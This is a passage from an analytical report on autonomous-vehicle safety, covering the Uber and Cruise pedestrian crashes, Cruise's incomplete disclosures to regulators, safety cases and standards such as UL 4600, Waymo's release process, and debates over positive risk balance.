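It called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Two other contributing factors were outside the company. Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing well enough.

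Visual Expert, a commentator's website on human factors, finds this ranking surprising because the NTSB listed the operator first even though it agreed that people are poor at monitoring automation. The criticism has some force, because if inattention is a predictable result of the job, whoever designed the job had more power to prevent it than whoever held it. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, seemed to take a similar view. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he calls the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so the order of its list matters less than whether it identified what to change.

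### The parts of a safety management system

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards, warnings and mistakes. In an interview with Aurora (2021), the company that bought Uber's self-driving group, Sumwalt says he prefers a definition from America's nuclear regulator, which stresses a collective commitment to put safety above competing goals. A safety management system turns some of that commitment into formal procedures. It has four parts, and each suggests a point at which Uber could have prevented Herzberg's death.

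Safety policy sets out who is responsible for what. A plan that gave an independent safety manager the power to refuse changes would have required someone outside operations to approve the move to one operator. That requirement might not have stopped the change, but Uber would at least have had to explain what would do the second operator's job.

Safety risk management means finding hazards and checking that something controls each of them. Uber had a separate reason for each of its decisions. Its engineers paused the braking to avoid false alarms and disabled the Volvo's system to avoid interference, and its managers removed the second operator because the tablet had simplified the work. An analysis that started from "a pedestrian crosses mid-block at night" would have considered these decisions together and shown that the software could not reliably predict the crossing and might not brake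 for it, which left a single operator as the only protection. Of the four parts, risk management had the best chance of preventing the death, because it could have led Uber to keep the Volvo's brakes on, lower the speed or restore the second operator.

Safety assurance means checking that the controls work in practice. If supervisors had watched video from one in 20 shifts, chosen at random, an operator who streamed television on every shift would have had a 92% chance of being caught within 50 shifts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Nobody has established how often this operator streamed television, but random checks would also have deterred others.

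Safety promotion covers training and communication. The NTSB criticised Uber for putting its phone rule in a general booklet rather than in a separate document that operators had to sign. A signature would probably have changed little, since the operator already knew the rule. After the crash, Uber introduced a way for employees to ask for testing to stop. This seems more useful, because operators were well placed to notice how hard it was to stay alert alone.

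### After the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and added a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. The updated software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalking and no longer paused before braking. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

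In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Developers can easily fix software for a crash they have already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in other situations. But it suggests that Uber's engineers were capable of fixing the technical faults, because within six months they had a version that avoided the simulated collision.

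The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a task the company expected to take until 2024. Aurora said the NTSB had closed this recommendation by June 2021 with the rare grade "Exceeds Recommended Action", but the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure to April 2024.

Regulators did less. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing on public roads, and that it evaluate those reports. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency. The lack of agreement is a fair reason not to set a pass mark, but a weak reason not to require companies to describe how they supervise their operators. By 2019, 16 developers had filed voluntary reports, while 62 held permits to test in California.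 NTSB (2023) classed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable, and NHTSA still lists both as open.

Arizona required almost nothing of Uber before the crash. The governor had signed an order 17 days earlier that required a written statement about vehicle safety only from companies testing with nobody on board. Uber had a person in every car, so it filed nothing. The state relied on the human supervisor as a safeguard without asking how Uber supervised her. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, another company could still have tested in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania, by contrast, published guidance asking companies to use either a second operator or enhanced training at speeds above 25 mph.

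Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

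### Is safety culture only visible in hindsight?

The NTSB notes that safety culture has no single definition, so investigators who search a company after a death can treat whatever lapses they find as evidence of a poor culture. Part of the case against Uber is open to this criticism. The NTSB counted Uber's patchy drug testing as such evidence, even though it found that drugs played no part in the operator's behaviour. It also did not check how many other developers had similar gaps and no deaths, so its investigation cannot show how much a weak safety culture raises the risk of a crash.

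However, the main criticisms of Uber do not depend on hindsight. Before March 2018, Uber was training its operators to expect jaywalkers and had caught 18 operators using phones. Researchers had documented automation complacency for decades, and an engineering society had published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators in 2015. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

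An auditor cannot measure an organisation's values directly, but can check records of some of their effects, such as who approved a change, whether that person also had a testing target to meet, and what happened to the hazards that employees reported. The records need to show what people did as well as what the rules required. Uber had a phone ban, cameras in its cars and a three-week training course, so a review of its documents alone might have been fairly favourable. But Uber had no record of how often supervisors checked the video, so an auditor who asked for one would have found the problem before the crash.

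## The Cruise crash of 2023 and what the company told regulators

By 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October that year, one of them hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's data and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators. It filed both reports with one of its California regulators (Cruise, 2024). Neither report assesses the company's safety processes more broadly.

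### The first impact

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both pulled away towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The impact threw her onto the Nissan's roof and then into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car began to brake only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph.

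Cruise's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and nearly two seconds before they collided, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, so it did not account for what might happen after a collision between them.

Cruise said in January 2024 that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent was more cautious, writing that the collision "may not have been avoidable". By its calculation, braking would have prevented contact only if it had begun by the moment she landed, which left no time to react. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, however. The Cruise car was then travelling at 7.9 metres per second and was about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. The braking needed to stop in that distance is

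7.9² / (2 × 23) ≈ 1.4 m/s²

This is gentler than most stops at a traffic light. Even after a one-second delay, braking at about 2 m/s² would have been enough, assuming she landed in the same place. So software that slowed the car whenever someone was hit in the next lane would probably have avoided her.

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems fair for most drivers, though by Exponent's figures a driver who responded in two seconds would have braked just in time. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that Exponent's standard shifts between a capable machine and an ordinary person. He also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. California law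 requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and to slow down or otherwise protect them.

### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started driving again with her underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision based partly on what they had hit and where on the car the impact was. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact, it could pull over to the outermost lane. Pulling over is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable, stopped state, though Koopman points out that the risk in that state does not have to be minimal.

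According to Exponent, the car pulled over because its software wrongly recorded a side impact. The software determined where an impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. Just before contact, the woman was so low and close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore tracked her as beside the car instead of in front of it.

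Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another.

The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. Cruise's collision rules treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. The car therefore drove off under a rule that already allowed for having hit a person.

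One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body held it back, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault, so the car was working as built, which is the situation ISO 21448 covers. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

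Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. According to Cruise's interview notes, one contractor described the woman "flung onto hood" and bumps that "you could see and hear". Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

### Who at Cruise knew

Cruise at first classified the crash as a minor collision. In an online "war room", its staff focused on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, but the clip ended before the robotaxi dragged her.

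A contractor at the scene had noticed blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told the war room's 77-member chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping. When asked whether the woman was under the car at the time, he answered "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered the movement. At 6:45, senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

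Around midday, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided not to, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

### What Cruise told each regulator

The table follows Quinn Emanuel's account. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid robotaxi rides.

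| Audience | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 3 October | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 3 October | Interrupted in the meeting; full copy sent at 1:40 p.m. | Nothing |
| DMV and highway patrol, 3 October | Disputed | Nothing explicit |
| CPUC phone call, 3 October | None; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered one | Nothing |
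| NHTSA one-day report, 3 October | None | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | Full video, several times | Confirmed the movement when officials asked |
| NHTSA ten-day report | None | "No updates" |
| CPUC written answers, 19 October | Full video | Mentioned pulling over, but not the dragging |
| NHTSA 30-day report, November | None | Said the car had pulled her forward |

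Cruise's plan was to play the 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood played it from home over a failing internet connection. At the NHTSA meeting, he paused it after the first impact to take questions and did not restart it. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting remembered showing the full video, but the DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

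Waiting for questions was a weak excuse in NHTSA's case, because the agency's email before the meeting had already asked how the car was controlled "following impact" and whether the system could tell that someone was trapped. Notes from Cruise's own preparatory meeting describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". After the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that it had gone "as well as it could", and noted that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Other employees recalled hearing that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved that the regulators had not noticed the dragging. Cruise also had a commercial reason to avoid the subject, since the DMV's director was at its offices that day for a meeting originally arranged to discuss expanding the fleet.

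Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city's questions about it, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its investigators read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they spoke to no regulators, and their clients were Cruise and General Motors.

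Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the more serious offence of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the charge in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's more charitable interpretation of Cruise's conduct toward NHTSA, but it does not prove that Cruise planned to deceive every agency.

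The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he did not know about the dragging. Cruise's deputy general counsel did know, and approved the report without any mention of it, although NHTSA's instructions ask for "post-crash details". Nobody reviewed the ten-day report before the paralegal filed it. Omissions like these could also distort outside checks such as the IIHS study, which relied on companies' own descriptions.

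In his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones. If he is right, replacing Cruise's executives would not solve the wider problem. A company that moves from apps to cars may keep answering only the questions it is asked, which would leave regulators unaware of any vehicle movement they did not know to ask about.

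### Suspension, fines and General Motors' exit

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour around an injured pedestrian and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise paused driverless operations in every city a few days later. In November, according to NHTSA, it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car still after the crash. Vogt resigned that month, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

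The fines were small. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, and the commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty that September, a figure KSFO also reports. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* says officials gave Cruise credit for its prompt internal investigation and cooperation.

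On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash cannot be the whole explanation. Losing the permit had stopped Cruise's business, but the three fines added up to only about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of GM's investment. Fines that small would have little effect on a company's decision about whether to volunteer bad news.

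### The favourable comparison

In September 2023, shortly before the crash, Cruise published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Researchers from the University of Michigan, Virginia Tech and General Motors built the human benchmark from about 5.6 million miles of ride-hail trips, in which drivers crashed about 65 times per million miles. Cruise reported 65% fewer crashes than these drivers, 94% fewer crashes in which its car was the main contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

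The design was reasonable because it compared Cruise with people doing similar work in the same city and included minor crashes that never reach police records. But even the main result was less secure than it looked, because the 2024 study *Initial Indications of Safety* used a different benchmark and period and found the opposite.

A million miles was also far too little driving to support any conclusion about severe injuries. At the rate in Waymo's Bay Area benchmark, human drivers would cover that distance without a serious crash about two-thirds of the time.

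More miles would have fixed that problem without exposing the fault that caused the dragging. The comparison counted collisions, so a car that stayed still after hitting a person would score the same as one that drove off with the person underneath. The October crash would have added one collision to Cruise's total. Cruise would probably have left it out of the separate count of collisions to which its car was the main contributor, because the Nissan started the crash. The comparison also could not show whether Cruise would be honest about a bad crash.

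Vogt and West nevertheless relied on Cruise's overall safety record when they kept the cars on the road. Cruise said the crash caused its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 1.7 such crashes over five million miles, and about half the time they would have one or none. Cruise's record was therefore no evidence that its cars were safer around pedestrians than human drivers. Even a much longer record would have been a poor reason to keep running cars with a serious fault that engineers had just found.

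### Better driving or better decisions

The case for technical capability starts with the software's failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. If it had, there would probably have been no second impact, no dragging and nothing to conceal. Candor alone would not have prevented the car from running over the pedestrian, and the dragging ended nine seconds after the impact, too soon for any manager to intervene. Improved software also works in every car at once, whereas procedures depend on people following them. Cruise had an incident playbook, but according to one employee, staff "aborted" it that night because it was "too manually intensive".

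Those who put operational culture first can accept all of this and still argue that an organisation has to decide what a car with known and unknown weaknesses may do, because no driver, human or software, will ever anticipate everything. Cruise chose to run cars without safety drivers and to let them move by themselves after hitting what might be a person. In August 2023, the DMV had asked Cruise to scale back its operations after a collision with a fire engine. After the October crash, Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks.

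The capability argument is stronger for the first impact. Koopman thinks a safety driver might have slowed down in time, but a fleet that needs one in every car is not a driverless service. Better prediction is the only remedy that would let a driverless service continue.

The dragging, however, supports Koopman's argument that a car should not move after such a collision until a remote assistant has confirmed that it is safe. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation. The car could have followed that rule, because it had detected a collision and treated the object as a possible person, and a remote assistant was about to connect. The rule would have worked even though the car misjudged where the impact occurred and had a faulty map, and it would also cover errors that nobody has anticipated. Remote assistants can make mistakes, as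 one did with the school bus in Austin, but this one would at least have had video of the woman being hit.

Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets had pushed Cruise towards moving its cars soon after a crash. Waiting would have blocked traffic very little. Cruise's own figures imply about 23 crashes per million miles, so a two-minute wait after each would have blocked traffic for about 46 minutes per million miles. False alarms would add to that, and on a freeway a stationary car might cause a worse crash. But on a 25 mph city street, a car that has hit what might be a person should clearly wait.

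The cultural explanation could become unfalsifiable. People also wrote the prediction software, so if every engineering decision counts as culture, every crash will confirm the explanation. A fairer test is whether the organisation could have acted differently with the same software. By that test, the rule about moving after a collision, the decision not to ground the fleet and the silence towards regulators were organisational failures, while the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision was technical.

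In May 2025, Koopman wrote that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had "barely" avoided repeating the Cruise dragging when one of its cars moved after a collision with an e-scooter rider. This suggests that moving too soon after a collision is a common weakness in robotaxi design and not solely the fault of Cruise's managers. It is also a reason for companies to report failures openly and accurately, because other developers cannot learn from them otherwise.

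Little empirical evidence separates the two explanations. Waymo's lower crash rate in the same city does not help, because the two companies differed in both software and management. *Initial Indications of Safety* provides slightly better evidence. It found that self-driving cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's driverless cars crashed more. Removing the supervisor is an operational decision, so this result gives some support to the cultural explanation, but the supervised miles came from an earlier period and partly from different software. A cleaner study would keep the software the same and change one operating rule. Robotaxi companies could do this with their own logs by replaying past collisions with and without a rule that the car must wait, and counting how often it would have moved with a person beside or beneath it.

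## The safety case: a written argument that a system is safe enough

Cruise's rule for moving after a collision assumed that its software could distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, but in a San Francisco collision it could not. A safety case makes a company write down and defend such assumptions. Aviation and nuclear engineers were writing safety cases long before robotaxi companies did.

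*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Every argument also rests on assumptions, which its writers accept as true without proof. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as a false assumption or a badly designed test. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method that requires the writers of a safety case to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

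### A robotaxi in heavy rain

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example argument for a driverless truck that runs between depots on motorways and must not drive in heavy snow. The argument's main claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operating limits.

The same structure works for a hypothetical robotaxi that can handle up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour. The main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk in heavier rain. Three smaller claims support it.

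| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car measures the rain correctly | In tests, each of its two rain monitors missed 1 downpour in 20 | The two monitors fail independently |
| It recognises when the rain is over the limit | The software gave the right answer at every rainfall rate in the tests | The car still drives safely just below the limit |
| It then stops somewhere safe | On a test track, 1 stop in 500 failed | Real roads offer similar places to stop |

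The argument is that a downpour is dangerous only if the car misses it or fails to stop safely. Suppose the car meets a downpour every 10,000 miles, and each miss or failed stop has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone. If the monitors fail independently, both miss the same downpour 1 time in 400. The rate of injury crashes is then

(1/10,000) × (1/400 + 1/500) × (1/100) = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per mile

or 0.0045 per million miles. The company's target for this hazard is 0.01, so the argument holds.

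The general template in Loba and colleagues' example lacks the claim about stopping, which may look too obvious to write down. They add it to show that templates have gaps. Stopping was the step that went wrong in the failure behind Waymo's flooding recall.

### One dirty pane of glass

A robotaxi drives through a downpour at full speed while both monitors report drizzle. This alone proves little, since the company expected it to happen once in 400 downpours. But an engineer finds that both monitors sit behind the same pane of glass, and that a film of dirt on it had obscured both at once.

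The assumption of independence is now false, so the company can no longer multiply 1/20 by 1/20. The two monitors could miss the same downpour as often as 1 time in 20, which would raise the injury rate to 0.052 per million miles, five times the target. Nobody has been hurt and the cars drive as they did the day before, but the company no longer has an adequate argument that they are safe in heavy rain.

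A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case is failing. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow and how often its emergency stops succeed. For the robotaxi, the natural indicator is how often it fails to detect a downpour. At the worst rate, the fleet would miss one every 200,000 miles, while the fault would injure someone only about once in 20 million miles. The indicator would warn of the fault about 100 times sooner than the crash record.

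The rain monitors are runtime monitors, which check during driving that the car is still in conditions it can handle. Their logs are good evidence about the stops they trigger, but the car records the downpours they miss as drizzle. To count those misses, the company needs an outside record, such as weather radar.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Loba and colleagues want the company to find the cause and then decide what to change. It might improve the sensors, narrow the operating limits or conclude that the threshold was wrong. Early thresholds are partly guesses, so they sometimes do need correcting. But a company that can raise the threshold after every breach never has to withdraw a claim, so somebody outside the engineering team should have to approve any new threshold.

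### Four standards for one car

Several standards apply to the same vehicle. The table lists the editions that Loba and colleagues cited in 2026, with an example of what each standard would cover in the rain case.

| Standard | Edition | Main concern | Rain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A rain sensor's circuit fails |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Misjudgements by a system that works as built | The sensor works but cannot tell spray from rain |
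| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain too few downpours at night |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Whether the whole safety case is complete | Nobody has considered what happens after the car stops |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Chen and colleagues, it covers the quality of training and test data and the monitoring of AI in service. They also describe ISO/TS 5083, which ties the other ISO documents together for automated driving. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the end-to-end driving company Wayve, doubt that compliance with standards alone can justify an end-to-end system, because the standards for such systems are too new.

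Koopman and Widen criticise carmakers for applying the older standards to each hazard separately and treating the vehicle as safe once every hazard is acceptable. A thousand hazards that each cause one injury crash per billion miles would look negligible individually, but together they would cause one per million miles, which is more than Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 per million. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks together.

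### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including risk analysis, testing, data, maintenance and the people who interact with the machine without driving it. It requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that it lets companies choose their own design process. The standard also sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its scope text, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

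Two companies could therefore both follow UL 4600 while aiming for very different levels of safety. This flexibility is useful because a delivery robot and a 40-tonne truck need different targets. But outsiders learn little from a company's claim to conform to UL 4600 unless the company also publishes its targets.

The standard requires safety performance indicators and a process for acting on the results. According to UL, the third edition, published in March 2023, defined one type of indicator more precisely and added requirements about behaviour after an incident. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian just over six months later. Any company that took the new requirements seriously would have had to explain in writing why its car could safely move after a collision.

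The company first audits its own safety case, and an independent assessor then reviews it. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the assessor could be an employee of the company when the first edition of the standard appeared, although Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside firm. The second edition gave the assessor a more substantive role. Companies don't receive a certificate for passing, and they don't have to announce the result.

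### Waymo's version

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain how Waymo constructs its safety case. The company sorts hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the machine, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to someone.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

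Waymo writes an acceptance criterion for each of its testing methods, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. For collision avoidance, the software must perform at least as well as Waymo's model of an attentive driver across groups of simulated conflicts.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. One compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers. Another sets target rates for cars that stop improperly or get stranded, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. Under the criterion for serious harm, Waymo examines how fast it is still discovering new kinds of dangerous situation, which would help show whether hazards on its roads are heavy-tailed. For traffic rules, Waymo uses measures such as success rates per encounter. Illegal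 passes per stopped school bus would be such a measure, so the company may already have the figure that would settle much of the dispute in Austin.

Waymo relies on expert judgement rather than adding the results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. This is more honest than a total built on guesses, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

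The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The board can attach conditions, such as excluding operation in dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or releasing the software in stages.

Staged release limits the damage from an unknown fault. If a fault injures someone once per million miles, a first stage of 50,000 miles has only a 5% chance of an injury, while a fleet driving four million miles a week would have about four injuries in its first week. But because the first stage will probably end without an injury, the company will catch the fault then only if it notices milder signs. Waymo's August 2025 release had reached most of the fleet before its first known school-bus violation.

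In another account of its process, Waymo (2025) says it checks the predictions it used to justify a release against crash data from the road. This is a real test, but for rare harms the results arrive long after the decision to release.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has audited how Waymo manages its safety case. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the auditors had reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme follows guidance from an industry consortium and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. The announcement does not mention UL 4600, although Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from that standard. The audit supports the claim that Waymo follows a sound process much more than it supports any particular conclusion the process reaches.

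TÜV SÜD also audited the remote assistance programme, with a site visit of several days, and found that it followed industry best practice. Two months later, a remote agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. This doesn't discredit the audit, since good training cannot prevent every mistake. But Waymo had said in the same announcement that its cars do not rely solely on what agents tell them, and the car in Austin acted on the wrong answer.

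Waymo has published the structure of its safety case, but not the detailed claims, the evidence for them or the weaknesses it has recorded. The 2025 paper also leaves out the targets, because Favarò and colleagues think that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Publishing a target for improper stops would not expose security flaws, which Waymo has good reason to keep private, and it would probably help industry and regulators reach that agreement.

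### Cars that take instructions

Some newer driving models take in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produce driving commands along with an explanation in words. A passenger could tell such a car to overtake or reverse, which creates a new hazard because the car might do so at the wrong moment.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer two reusable argument templates for these models, one supporting the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first claim but be useless. They analysed what instructions could do in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and waiting at an intersection, and then applied the templates to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a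 camera.

The resulting safety case covers SimLingo only in the CARLA simulator, where the other road users behave randomly, so even if every claim in it were true, it would not show that the model is safe on a real street. The method also requires each instruction to be labelled as safe or dangerous in its context, but "Turn left after the white van" could be either if there are two white vans. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading language, conflicts between inputs, and the handling of uncertainty to future work. Real passengers will give many ambiguous instructions, so the templates do not yet support putting such a car on the road.

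Harmless words can also be dangerous because they are false, as the remote agent's "No" was in Austin.

Lee and colleagues also warn that when a system is built on another company's AI model, that company may update the model without the system owner having any control over the change. The safety case would then describe software that the car no longer runs.

### Safer on average, or within several limits

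A safety case still needs a definition of "safe enough". The most common is positive risk balance, which for automated cars means causing no more harm than human drivers do in comparable conditions. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that licensing automated cars could be justified only if they were expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The best argument for making this the only test is that more people would die if deployment waited for a stricter standard. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a report that popularised the idea of deploying cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

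Koopman accepts positive risk balance as one requirement among several. Even if overall risk is low, he says, cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, drive in ways that would be negligent in a person, or behave badly enough to justify a recall (Koopman, 2024). In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he says a company should meet all these limits before it optimises anything else. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) also says the industry's usual standard, absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. He compares it to calling food edible because it contains no poison.

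An average can hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If human drivers in a city killed 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians a year, a driverless fleet with that effect would kill 10 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians.

When a system is compared with an average, the software can also get credit for benefits that come from something else. Koopman and Widen cite data on an automation feature whose early users crashed 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment. The cars still did much better than the average American vehicle, which had fewer modern safety features, so comparing the two would have made the automation look good even though it was making these cars less safe.

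A company also will not have driven enough miles to measure deaths when it has to decide whether to deploy. Another objection is legal. Courts judge what a driver did in a particular case, and Koopman and Widen remark that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not earn "one free homicide".

The argument for several limits also has weaknesses. In the invented city, a strict rule against extra pedestrian deaths would keep the fleet off the road. Each year of delay would save 20 pedestrians but lead to 70 other deaths. Koopman and Widen concede that their approach may reduce the total benefit. The company could often, but not always, avoid the choice by keeping its cars off streets with many pedestrians.

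Adding more limits also makes a fleet more likely to fail one by chance. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups of people. If a regulator tests each group separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that the fleet will appear worse for at least one group (1 − 0.95²⁰). Regulators would have to choose a few groups in advance and wait for enough data on each.

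A literal ban on operating with known defects would take every fleet off the road, because large software systems always have some. Waymo formally tracks any risk that remains above "very low" and sets a deadline for resolving it, so its cars can evidently run while some of these risks are unresolved. A workable rule would cover only serious defects, set a deadline for fixing each one, and restrict the cars until the company has a working fix.

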